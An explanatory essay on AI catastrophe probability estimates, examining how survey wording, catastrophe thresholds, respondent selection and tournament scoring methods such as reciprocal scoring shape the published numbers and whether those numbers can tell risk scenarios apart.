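# Can probability estimates for AI catastrophe tell competing scenarios apart?

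## What the estimates claim and what it means for them to discriminate

A probability estimate for AI catastrophe is a number that a person or group assigns to the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause harm on a very large scale. Researchers collect these estimates in surveys and forecasting tournaments, analysts calculate them from models of how an accident or attack might unfold, and public figures offer them in interviews, often under the nickname p(doom). Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has put the chance below 0.01%, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put it above 99%. Anyone who wants to act on the estimates has to find out whether such gaps come from different views of the same future or from answers to different questions. They then face the harder problem of whether any of the numbers can be used to distinguish a more dangerous course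 of events from a less dangerous one.

### Two figures that seem to conflict

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI specialists in the autumn of 2025. Over three rounds of the Delphi method, participants saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own. One of the 24 risks was "dangerous capabilities", meaning AI systems that acquire abilities, such as weapons development or cyber-offence, that raise their potential for mass harm. On average, the specialists gave this risk a 21.5% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years.

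Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a much lower figure, from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the institute ran in 2022. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. (Superforecasters are people who were highly accurate in earlier tournaments, mostly on short-run geopolitical questions.) That is about one in 260 over most of a century, compared with the other group's estimate of about one in five within five years. If both groups were estimating the same thing, the superforecasters' number should be the larger one, because a longer period leaves more time for things to go wrong.

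The estimates differ most in their catastrophe threshold, the harm an event must reach to count. For Saeri and colleagues, an event counted if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would therefore qualify. The XPT question required the human population to fall below 5,000, which would leave fewer than one person in a million alive.

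The deadlines (autumn 2030 and 2100) and the conditions also differ. The 21.5% applies to a "business as usual" world in which companies and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks. When the same specialists assumed "pragmatic", cost-effective safeguards, their estimate fell to 12%. The XPT participants were given no such assumption, so they had to allow for whatever governments might do.

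One person could therefore accept both estimates without contradiction. An event can't be more likely than a broader event that contains it, or more likely to happen by an earlier date than by a later one. The Delphi question covers a broader range of harm over a shorter period, so neither event contains the other, and these rules don't determine which should have the higher probability.

Saeri and colleagues try to bring the questions closer together by using XPT participants' forecasts of a lesser catastrophe, the death of more than 10% of humanity. The median forecasts for 2030 were 0.01% among superforecasters and 0.35% among AI experts. The deadlines now match, but the thresholds still differ, at about 800 million deaths and one million. Nobody can work out how much of the remaining gap is a difference of opinion, because neither group answered the other's question.

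The effect of the threshold is clearer when the same panel gives estimates for two thresholds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the May–June 2026 round of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. For an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity by the same date, the median was only 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Changing the threshold therefore changed the estimate by a factor of at least twelve, compared with a factor of five for changing the assumption about progress.

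Other thresholds do not require anyone to die. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which would include a world where everyone is alive but people have permanently lost control of their future.

| Source | Harm that counts | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute (LEAP) | At least 50 deaths, or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | None |
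| Saeri and colleagues | Over 1 million deaths, or over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale intangible harm | Autumn 2030 | No new safeguards, or pragmatic ones |
| Forecasting Research Institute (LEAP) | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2030, 2050 or 2100 | Slow or rapid AI progress by 2030 |
| Hadshar (XPT) | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2030, 2050 or 2100 | None |
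| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None, or 100 years | None |
| Hadshar (XPT) | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2030, 2050 or 2100 | None |

Even within one row, an average can mix answers that use different thresholds. Saeri and colleagues concede that their specialists may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to picture, and that the alternatives may not be equally bad, since a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

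People who repeat an estimate also tend to leave out its definitions. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens by describing the Delphi result as a one-in-five chance of harm that "could kill millions". That sentence omits the alternatives of financial loss and intangible harm, so a reader would take the whole 21.5% for a forecast of mass death.

P(doom) may have no fixed definition. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes it as a subjective probability with no standard method behind it, and lists extinction, permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilisation among the things people mean by "doom". In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave two estimates that could each count as his p(doom), depending on the definition: about 50% that humanity will have irreversibly spoiled its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and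 about 20% that there will be an AI takeover.

Differences in definition do not explain all of the disagreement between estimates. On the same XPT question, extinction from AI by 2100, the superforecasters' median was 0.38% and the domain experts' was 3%. The organisers chose the domain experts for their knowledge of the subject, whatever their record as forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* credits both groups with "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future". The superforecasters have a record on short-run questions and the experts know the field, but neither claim settles which median is more accurate.

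### What a probability means when the event happens once or never

An insurer can count fires among similar houses and use the resulting frequency, or base rate, as the probability of a fire. The 3% and the 0.38% cannot be frequencies of that kind, because we cannot count extinctions across many similar planets where advanced AI arrived. They are subjective probabilities, which measure how strongly a person believes something. Someone who says 3% thinks extinction is about as likely as drawing a red ball, blindfolded, from an urn with 3 red balls and 97 white ones. Saeri and colleagues write that their values "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

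If humanity survives to 2100, that will hardly show the 3% estimate to be wrong, since it implies a 97% probability of survival. The 0.38% estimate implies 99.62%. Survival would therefore favour the lower estimate by a ratio of 99.62 to 97, or about 1.03. An observer who had found the two equally credible beforehand could then move from 50% to a little under 51% in favour of the lower one. Extinction would leave hardly anyone to compare the estimates, although it would favour the higher one by almost eight to one.

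A single event can refute a forecaster only if they gave it a probability of 0% or 100%, because any other estimate allows for both outcomes. We can check right away whether a forecaster's estimates are consistent with each other (extinction can't be more likely than the death of at least a tenth of humanity), but this is a weak check, because consistent estimates can still be far from the truth. Learning more about a forecaster requires many forecasts of many events, which we can then assess in two separate ways.

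### The forecaster who is right about the rain and no help with the umbrella

Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a town, and every evening a weather forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain for the next day. If it rains on 60 of 200 days, her forecasts are perfectly calibrated, meaning that her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Similarly, if a calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 10% chance, about a tenth of them happen. But because she gives the same forecast before rainy and dry days, her forecasts can't help people decide which days to take an umbrella.

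Her rival says 90% on 50 of the days, and it rains on 45 of them. He says 10% on the other 150, and it rains on 15. His forecasts are as well calibrated as hers, but they also discriminate between rainy and dry days. Discrimination is the degree to which a forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

A forecaster can also discriminate perfectly while being badly calibrated. Suppose a third forecaster says 60% before every rainy day and 55% before every dry one. His numbers are far from the actual frequencies, but they separate rainy days from dry ones without error. Anyone who noticed the pattern could correct his forecasts by reading "60%" as "rain" and "55%" as "dry". Relabelling can't help the forecaster who always says 30%, because her forecast is the same every day.

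Good calibration is even easier to achieve when disasters are rare. If someone gives a 1% probability to each of a hundred possible disasters and one of them happens, their estimates are perfectly calibrated, but they gave no more warning of that disaster than of the others. Likewise, a panel that gave 5% to every AI scenario might be right about the overall frequency, but its estimates wouldn't help a government choose between securing laboratories and protecting power grids. Saeri and colleagues set out to rank risks for that kind of choice, so their study depends on discrimination at least as much as on the level of the estimates.

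Psychologists and medical researchers call this capacity in an instrument discriminative validity. A depression questionnaire has it if people whom clinicians have diagnosed with depression score higher than people without the diagnosis. If we treat an elicited probability as an instrument's reading, it has discriminative validity to the extent that it separates cases that really differ.

The term closely resembles "discriminant validity", which means something else. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced discriminant validity in 1959 as a requirement that measures of different things not correlate too strongly. For example, if scores on a depression questionnaire correlate almost perfectly with scores on an anxiety questionnaire, both may reflect general distress.

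An estimate can have one kind of validity without the other. Suppose every member of a panel rates an AI-assisted pandemic exactly ten percentage points above AI-assisted fraud, and the members differ only in how worried they are overall. Every member's ratings separate the two scenarios, but the ratings correlate perfectly across the panel, which suggests that general worry about AI drives both answers. A critic who complains that someone's risk estimates all reflect a single mood is raising Campbell and Fiske's problem, but those estimates may still separate the scenarios.

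### Three tests

Checking whether estimates differ between scenarios is the easiest test, because it requires only the estimates. LEAP's experts gave different numbers for slow and rapid AI progress, so they at least treat the two as different. But this shows only what the experts believe. If the town's forecaster started saying 20% on Mondays and 40% on Tuesdays, her forecasts would vary without being any more useful.

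A stronger test compares forecasts with outcomes and asks whether events that happened had received higher probabilities than events that did not. This requires resolved questions, whose outcomes are now known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 XPT questions have resolved. They cover topics such as AI benchmarks, renewable energy and nuclear weapons over short periods, so even an excellent record on them would be strong evidence about extinction forecasts only if that accuracy carried over to a different kind of event. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews forecasts of when AI will match people at most economically valuable work and finds that this field also lacks resolved forecasts with which to check calibration.

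The remaining test is whether evidence can show which of two rival camps of forecasters to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about AI. The "concerned" participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the "skeptical" ones put it at 0.12%, more than 150 times lower. Argument alone seems to do little to narrow such gaps. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion in the XPT, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially move either side. Unclear terms can't explain all of the disagreement either, since Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines and risks.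 An event before the catastrophe could separate the camps if they gave it clearly different probabilities. If they expect much the same things to happen until shortly before the catastrophe, the evidence will arrive too late to be useful.

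## How survey questions produce the numbers

A survey organiser decides whom to invite, and some of those people reply. Their answers depend partly on the question's wording and the required answer format. The organiser then summarises hundreds of answers as one figure. Each of these steps can change the published estimate even if nobody changes their mind about AI.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It gives different versions of the same question to randomly chosen participants, which makes it unusually easy to see how the questions affect the answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes the autumn 2023 survey, which had 2,778 participants.

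### The people who answer

The organisers tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues for AI research (five conferences and a journal). They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but messages to 1,607 of those people bounced or failed. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 (15%) took part. People who publish at these venues know AI research, but they may not be skilled at forecasting, as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* concedes, or understand the non-technical factors that may decide how dangerous AI becomes.

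A response rate of 15% is ordinary for a survey this large, but it leaves room for large errors. More than half of the participants gave extinction or something similar at least a 5% chance. If worried researchers were much more likely to reply than their colleagues, the median for everyone invited could be far lower.

The organisers took two main precautions. Their invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk, and they offered every participant $50 after a pilot in which payment had clearly raised the response rate. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which the survey's lead researcher wrote in reply to critics, adds some checks on who took part. About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. Only 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of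 smarter-than-human machines. Participants who had thought little or very little about the subject gave a median estimate of 5%, the same as everyone else.

That last result is good evidence against the idea that AI safety enthusiasts were overrepresented in the survey and raised the median. It is weaker evidence about the researchers who ignored the invitation, since even the participants with no interest in AI risk had chosen to spend 15 minutes on the future of AI. The known biases also point in different directions. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia replied at 84% of the average rate and gave higher medians for extinction or disempowerment.

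### One outcome, four questions

The 2023 survey included four questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. Each participant received one of the first three in the table, chosen at random, and nearly everyone also answered the last one.

| Question | What the participant had to judge | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | The probability that further progress in AI leads to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
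| Loss of control | The probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing that outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100-year | The same as the general question, but "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Five outcomes | How much of 100% to give to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" long-run effects, assuming that machines come to do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

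Losing control of AI systems is one way AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the loss-of-control question describes a narrower event than the general question, and its probability can't be higher. Yet the participants who were asked it gave higher answers. Their median was twice that for the general question, and their mean was 3.2 percentage points higher. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because with answers this scattered (the standard deviations were 26 and 23 points), the means of two random groups of this size would typically differ by about 1.2 points. The loss-of-control question also had the higher mean in 2022, at 20.5% compared with 15.7%, although the groups were much smaller. Naming a cause seems to have made the outcome look more likely to participants.

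The deadline in the 100-year question had a weaker effect. It lowered the mean by 1.8 points, which could be chance, and did not change the median. Most participants may expect the danger to come within a century if it comes at all, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline, and the answers fit either explanation.

The five-outcomes question is the most puzzling. It counts any extremely bad effect and assumes that highly capable machines will eventually arrive. Both features should raise the probability, yet the mean answer was little more than half that of the general question. This may be because participants had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and gave less to the worst to leave room for the other four. Even with the same wording, the result can depend on who asks and when. AI Impacts obtained a median of 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023,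 whereas a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, who invited authors from two of the same conferences, obtained 2%.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* calls the answers to the extinction questions "mostly consistent". That is fair if the aim is to find out whether AI researchers generally dismiss the danger, because they don't under any of the wordings. The consistency is much less impressive if the aim is to compare risks, because changing the wording produced a twofold difference, which would count as a finding if it appeared between two risks.

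The answers also do not show how much of the probability participants assigned to literal extinction and how much to disempowerment or other disasters, as AI Impacts concedes. It adds that some participants wrote in risks other than extinction, and that AI researchers often seem more concerned about those risks.

### Why the median doubled in a year

The median on the general question was 5% in 2023 and 10% in the next round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, says that the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. They removed people they had invited by mistake and analysed the answers of 1,580. The organisers believe that researchers at the leading AI companies are under-represented, because those companies publish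 less and less at the venues where the survey gets its names.

The median doubled from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The median exaggerates the change because participants favour round numbers. On the general question in 2023, at least half gave 5% or less and 47% gave 10% or more, so no more than about 3% can have given anything in between. A small shift in opinion can therefore move the median straight from 5% to 10%. According to Portfolio, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered any of the three extinction questions in 2024 gave 10% or more. The corresponding share in 2023, weighting the three questions by their number of answers, was about 47%. Some of this increase of about four percentage points may reflect a change in who replied.

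SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, also gives a median of 10% for the 1,489 answers. The median doesn't show how widely the answers varied, and they varied far more between participants than between the two years. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that the 2024 answers had a lower quartile of 1% and an upper quartile of 25%, and he concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

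### Percentages, years and odds

AI Impacts also asked its timing questions in two ways. Half of the participants named the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and (usually) 50 years. Someone with a settled view should describe the same curve of probability over time either way. The organisers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves.

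The half of participants who named years put the 50% point for machines that outperform people at every task 17 years away, while the half who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing usually shifts answers by ten to 15 years when the definition is held fixed. The gap grows when the definition changes too. In 2023 participants expected machines to be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply by 2047 but every *occupation* by 2116, although an occupation would seem to be made up of tasks. AI Impacts does not know what causes this gap, which was still 56 years in the 2024 round.

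The way a question is asked can greatly change people's estimates of very small probabilities. Karger and colleagues tested this with college graduates in an experiment alongside the XPT. Before estimating the risk of extinction, some of the graduates saw the odds of other unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. They then gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the risk from AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of graduates who answered in the ordinary way. A drop of six orders of magnitude, or a factor of a million, would take an estimate from 5% to 1 in 20 million. Because the experiment changed both the examples and the form of the answer, it doesn't show how much each contributed.

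A result like this is possible partly because people who answer in percentages tend to use whole numbers, and the smallest one above zero is 1%. Someone who thinks extinction is less likely than death by lightning would have to write a number below 0.0003%, which hardly anyone does unprompted. In the "1 in X" form, they can make their estimate ten times smaller by adding a zero.

Small errors also matter more when the probability is low. An error of one percentage point barely changes an estimate of 50%, but it raises an estimate of 0.01% to 1.01%, about a hundred times higher. If two people in every hundred misread a question and answer 50%, they add about one point to the mean. That would be hard to notice in a mean of 16%, but if everyone else believed the risk was 0.01%, nearly all of the reported mean would come from the misreadings.

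Finally, people get little practice in everyday life at telling a 1 in 10,000 chance from a 1 in 10 million chance. Both feel like "almost certainly not", so people who have only that feeling to go on have to take their number from the form and the examples.

### Would experts be steadier?

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* suggests that expertise and quantitative training might protect researchers from such a large effect, and AI Impacts gives several reasons to think so. A researcher whose real estimate was 0.0001% but who felt obliged to give a whole number would presumably write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many participants gave 10% or 50%, and they were probably not all trying to express a tiny number. Researchers who had thought a lot about the social impacts of advanced AI also gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who had not. If examples of other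 rare events sharply lowered estimates, the first group should have given lower numbers, since they would probably have come across such examples already.

The argument about rounding works well against one kind of error, in which a person has a tiny probability in mind and translates it badly into a percentage. It works less well if the person has no number in mind until asked. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is "unlikely, but worth worrying about" may settle on 5% when given a scale from 0 to 100, but might express the same attitude as 1 in 100,000 after reading about the odds of being struck by lightning.

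The evidence from researchers who had thought longest is indirect too. People who already believe AI is dangerous have more reason to keep thinking about it, while people who decide the risk is negligible may move on. Higher estimates among those who had thought longest would then be weak evidence of how steady anyone's numbers are. A direct test would give a random half of the researchers the lightning example and the "1 in X" form. AI Impacts reports no such test, so the claim that experts are less affected remains a reasonable guess.

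AI Impacts also correctly notes that the effect has, to its knowledge, appeared only once, and that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more accurate. When two groups' answers differ by a factor of nearly a million, at least one set must be very wrong, but the experiment can't show which.

### A lecture audience at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about a book he had co-written, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's answers to a version of AI Impacts' general question. Before the talk, the median answer was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%, compared with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the researchers in the 2023 survey.

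The respondents had chosen to attend an evening event about the claim that AI might kill everyone, so they were hardly a cross-section of the public, or even of Harvard. About 180 people attended, and the figures come from the 89 whose answers before and after the event could be matched. The wording also differed, because Kestin and Soares told respondents to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", which excludes futures in which governments step in. Respondents chose one of seven ranges instead of writing a number, and the lowest range was "under 5%". The analysis counted every answer in that range as 2.5% when calculating the mean, so an estimate of one in a million was counted as 25,000 times its actual value.

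The study can't show how much each difference contributes to the tenfold gap between the medians. Kestin and Soares themselves list the self-selected audience, the different populations, the added clause, the ranges and the intervening two years as likely causes. The added clause alone probably doesn't explain the gap. When Saeri and colleagues asked the same specialists about worlds with and without new safeguards, the estimate for dangerous capabilities changed by less than a factor of two.

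Another question in the study gives better evidence of self-selection because earlier surveys used the same wording. It asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, in the exact words of a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety. Among the matched respondents, 93% agreed before the talk, compared with 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in the earlier surveys. Opinions may have changed since those surveys, but a gap of more than 50 points from the undergraduates suggests that the audience was already unusual before the talk.

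The talk then raised the median to the 60–80% range and the mean to 56.9%. Most people kept the same answer, and 29 of the 35 who changed it moved up. Among the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine moved up and none moved down. Among the ten self-described experts, none moved up and two moved down. This fits the idea that settled views are harder to shift, but ten people are too few to establish it.

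### How large a difference has to be

Suppose one scenario receives an estimate of 6% and another, in a separately worded question, receives 4%. The ratio of the estimates is 1.5, but if wording can change it by up to a factor of two in either direction, the ratio of the underlying beliefs could be anything from 0.75 to 3. That range includes 1, so people may consider the two scenarios equally likely, or the second more likely. If wording can change the ratio by up to a factor of *k*, estimates that differ by less than a factor of *k* are not evidence of a difference in belief.

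The AI Impacts questions suggest that *k* is at least two for AI researchers, since the medians ranged from 5% to 10% and the means from 9% to 19.4%. It could be far larger for members of the public judging very unlikely events. Using the same answer format for every scenario should help, because a format that inflates one estimate will probably inflate the others too. But the median doubled between the general and loss-of-control questions, which used the same format and differed only in how they described the cause.

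## Forecasting tournaments and standing panels

AI Impacts' survey took little time and paid participants the same whatever they answered. Organisers of forecasting tournaments try to get more considered estimates. They recruit people to take part over weeks or months, offer prizes, ask participants to explain their forecasts to one another, and let them revise. Tournaments differ from the Delphi method mainly because participants compete for prizes. The work can be demanding, and one XPT participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics, in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results.

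### Four stages and little movement

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate or general existential risk. They began by forecasting alone. In the second stage, they joined teams of only superforecasters or only experts, compared reasons and updated their forecasts. The organisers then merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. In the last stage, each team read a summary of another team's forecasts and arguments, and its members could revise their own forecasts once more.

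The final medians for 2100 were still far apart:

| Outcome by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median domain expert |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |
| Any cause kills over 10% of people within five years | 9% | 20% |
| Any cause leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 1% | 6% |

The domain experts in the two AI rows are AI experts, while the rows for any cause pool experts from different fields. The AI experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe was almost six times the superforecasters'. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median suggests that the superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe ending in extinction at about 18%, and the experts put it at 25%. These figures are approximate because the median forecaster may be a different person on each question.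 The two groups therefore seem to disagree much more about whether AI will cause a catastrophe than about how bad one would be.

The superforecasters expected slower AI progress than the AI experts did, but that explains only part of the gap between their estimates. After the tournament, the organisers asked the superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people across most mental work, would exist by 2070. Their median for extinction rose from 0.38% to 1%, according to the working paper, as quoted by the blog Astral Codex Ten. That was still a third of the AI experts' estimate without the assumption.

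The experts were an unusual sample, though. About 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the final expert medians reflect only the half or so who stayed. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement consider AI a leading threat to humanity. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, said he had noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, although he interacted with only a small fraction of the participants.

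Four months of discussion changed few minds. In their journal article on the tournament, Karger and colleagues suspect this was because participants faced little risk that the outcome would ever embarrass them, and so looked for evidence that confirmed their views. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, where they could soon be proved wrong. That pattern fits the explanation, but it would also appear if those participants sincerely expected the danger to arrive late.

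The tournament's format may partly explain why the dispute persisted. McCluskey complained that the organisers had spread the debate over 59 questions and asked everyone to work on at least 15, when he wanted to concentrate on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI might become superhuman. Another participant said that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten the details, and that their team was about a dozen mostly anonymous users. The XPT is good evidence that slow written debate among strangers doesn't settle this dispute, but it is weaker evidence that nothing could. In one small check, the institute went back to a few of the forecasters in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and found that most of them kept their estimates despite the new events.

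### A prize nobody could collect

Tournament organisers normally wait for the outcome and pay the people whose forecasts came closest. That is hard to do for the XPT's forecasts for 2100, because few participants will be alive then, and no organisers or participants will be left if AI has caused extinction.

Even a forecaster who expected to live that long would have a reason to understate the risk. Suppose the organisers promise $100, minus $100 times the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for extinction and 0 for survival. A forecaster can collect only if humanity survives, and the prize is then $100 × (1 − *p*²), where *p* is the stated probability. That is largest when *p* is zero, whatever the forecaster believes. The incentive is tiny, since answering 3% pays $99.91 and answering zero pays $100. A participant who cares at all about honesty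 would ignore the nine-cent difference, but it wouldn't motivate careful thought either.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the wider problem as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Organisers can score forecasts about next year rigorously, but such forecasts may reveal little about the end of the century, and the questions that matter most may take decades to resolve. The XPT's organisers therefore offered most of the prize money for things other than long-range forecasts, including persuasive arguments, forecasts of nearer events and predictions of what other participants would say.

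### Forecasting the other team

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes paying people to predict one another's answers to questions that nobody can resolve. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and splits them into two teams that can't communicate with each other, though members of the same team may share research. Each person submits a forecast, and the organiser pays them according to how close it is to the other team's median forecast. The XPT's organisers call skill at predicting other people's forecasts "intersubjective accuracy".

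Suppose two teams estimate the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Team A's three members answer 0.5%, 1% and 4%. Team B's answer 1%, 2% and 3%, so Team B's median is 2%. Team A's answers miss that median by 1.5, 1 and 2 percentage points respectively, and the organiser can pay the largest prize that same afternoon to the member who answered 1%.

This may not produce good forecasts, since a team could just as well agree on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues give an example in which Anna, Bob and Charlie each estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win money only if all three give the same number. They can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each answer is stable because once all three people have settled on it, anyone who changes their answer loses the prize.

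But suppose Anna always does the serious work, and Bob and Charlie know that at least one of the three does. They can match her only by doing the work too. When the players are careful, the accurate answer becomes a Schelling point, an answer that people can settle on without talking because each expects the others to choose it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the method's appeal in these terms.

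### Does it reward the truth or the consensus?

The argument about Anna also assumes that everyone expects careful work to lead the others to the same answer. That is plausible for next month's oil price, but the XPT's participants had good reason to doubt it for AI. A forecaster might believe after months of study that the risk of extinction is 20%, but know that skilled forecasters usually say about 1%. If she answers 20%, she will miss the other team's median by about 19 percentage points. Her best chance of a prize is to answer 1% instead of giving her own estimate.

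We can see how strong this pull is in the model that Karger and colleagues use to defend the method. A forecaster loses *α* times the squared distance between her answer and the truth, because she cares about being right, and *π* times its squared distance from the average answer, because of the prize. Her best answer *f* is a weighted average:

*f* = (*α* × her estimate of the truth + *π* × the average she expects from others) / (*α* + *π*)

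In the model, each forecaster receives an independent and unbiased clue about the truth, so she expects the others' answers to match her own best guess, and she reports her real estimate. But if she expects the others to answer *b* points lower than her estimate, her answer falls by *πb*/(*α* + *π*) points. When she gives the truth (*α*) and the prize (*π*) equal weight, she moves halfway to the answer she expects from the others. A bigger prize should make her work harder, but it also moves her answer further from her own estimate.

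The method's inventors expect such gaps to be rare among forecasters with strong records, who have little reason to think their peers are biased. They also argue that if one forecaster finds evidence that others may miss, someone on the other team will probably find it too. If each of the 50 people on that team has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. However, one discovery may not move a team's median, because the discoverer has to convince enough teammates. The XPT's participants could read one another's arguments about AI for months, and few were convinced.

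The best evidence for reciprocal scoring is an experiment in the same paper, a preprint that had not been peer reviewed. In early June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online made forecasts for 30 June on ten subjects, including oil prices, COVID-19 cases and the temperature in New York. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. They told one group that the most accurate forecasters would win $100, another that the prizes would go to those closest to a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and the third that the winners would be drawn by lot. On the main standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal scoring group and −0.34 for the lottery group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of forecasts, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than rewarding accuracy (−0.51 compared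 with −0.61) but still better than the lottery (−0.32).

So people who try to match skilled forecasters can be about as accurate as people who try to match reality, at least when the skilled forecasters are accurate, as they were on these questions (median error −0.87). Whether superforecasters are also accurate about AI extinction is disputed, and an experiment with questions about the next four weeks can't settle it.

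Karger and colleagues also tried the method on a question whose answer could not be checked. In August 2020 they asked two teams, each of about a dozen highly accurate forecasters, how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under each of 13 policies or bundles of policies. The teams had no contact, yet they ranked the policies in much the same order by lives saved in 2020, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean identical rankings). This agreement suggests that the differences between their estimates for the policy scenarios reflected more than individual whim.

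Despite their agreement, the forecasters shared a large error. Assuming no new policy, their combined median was about 280,000 COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 110,000 in 2021. The United States reported just under 379,000 in 2020 and almost 317,000 in 2021 by the end of September. Their ranking of the policies is harder to check. Later research agreed that banning large gatherings did relatively little, but several studies found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had rated as the most effective single policy. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of the 19 who responded admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. They put the average difference at only about 15%, but they had no reason to expect their peers to be wrong about COVID-19 deaths by a factor of ten.

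Karger and colleagues advise organisers to treat this kind of scoring "warily", as an imperfect proxy for accuracy, and to trust it only where it has been shown to reduce noise or bias or to help predict real events. They suggest asking forecasters to predict the other team's answer to every long-run question as well as giving their own. Forecasters would then get some feedback within days, and researchers could eventually compare their skill at predicting the other team with their skill at predicting events.

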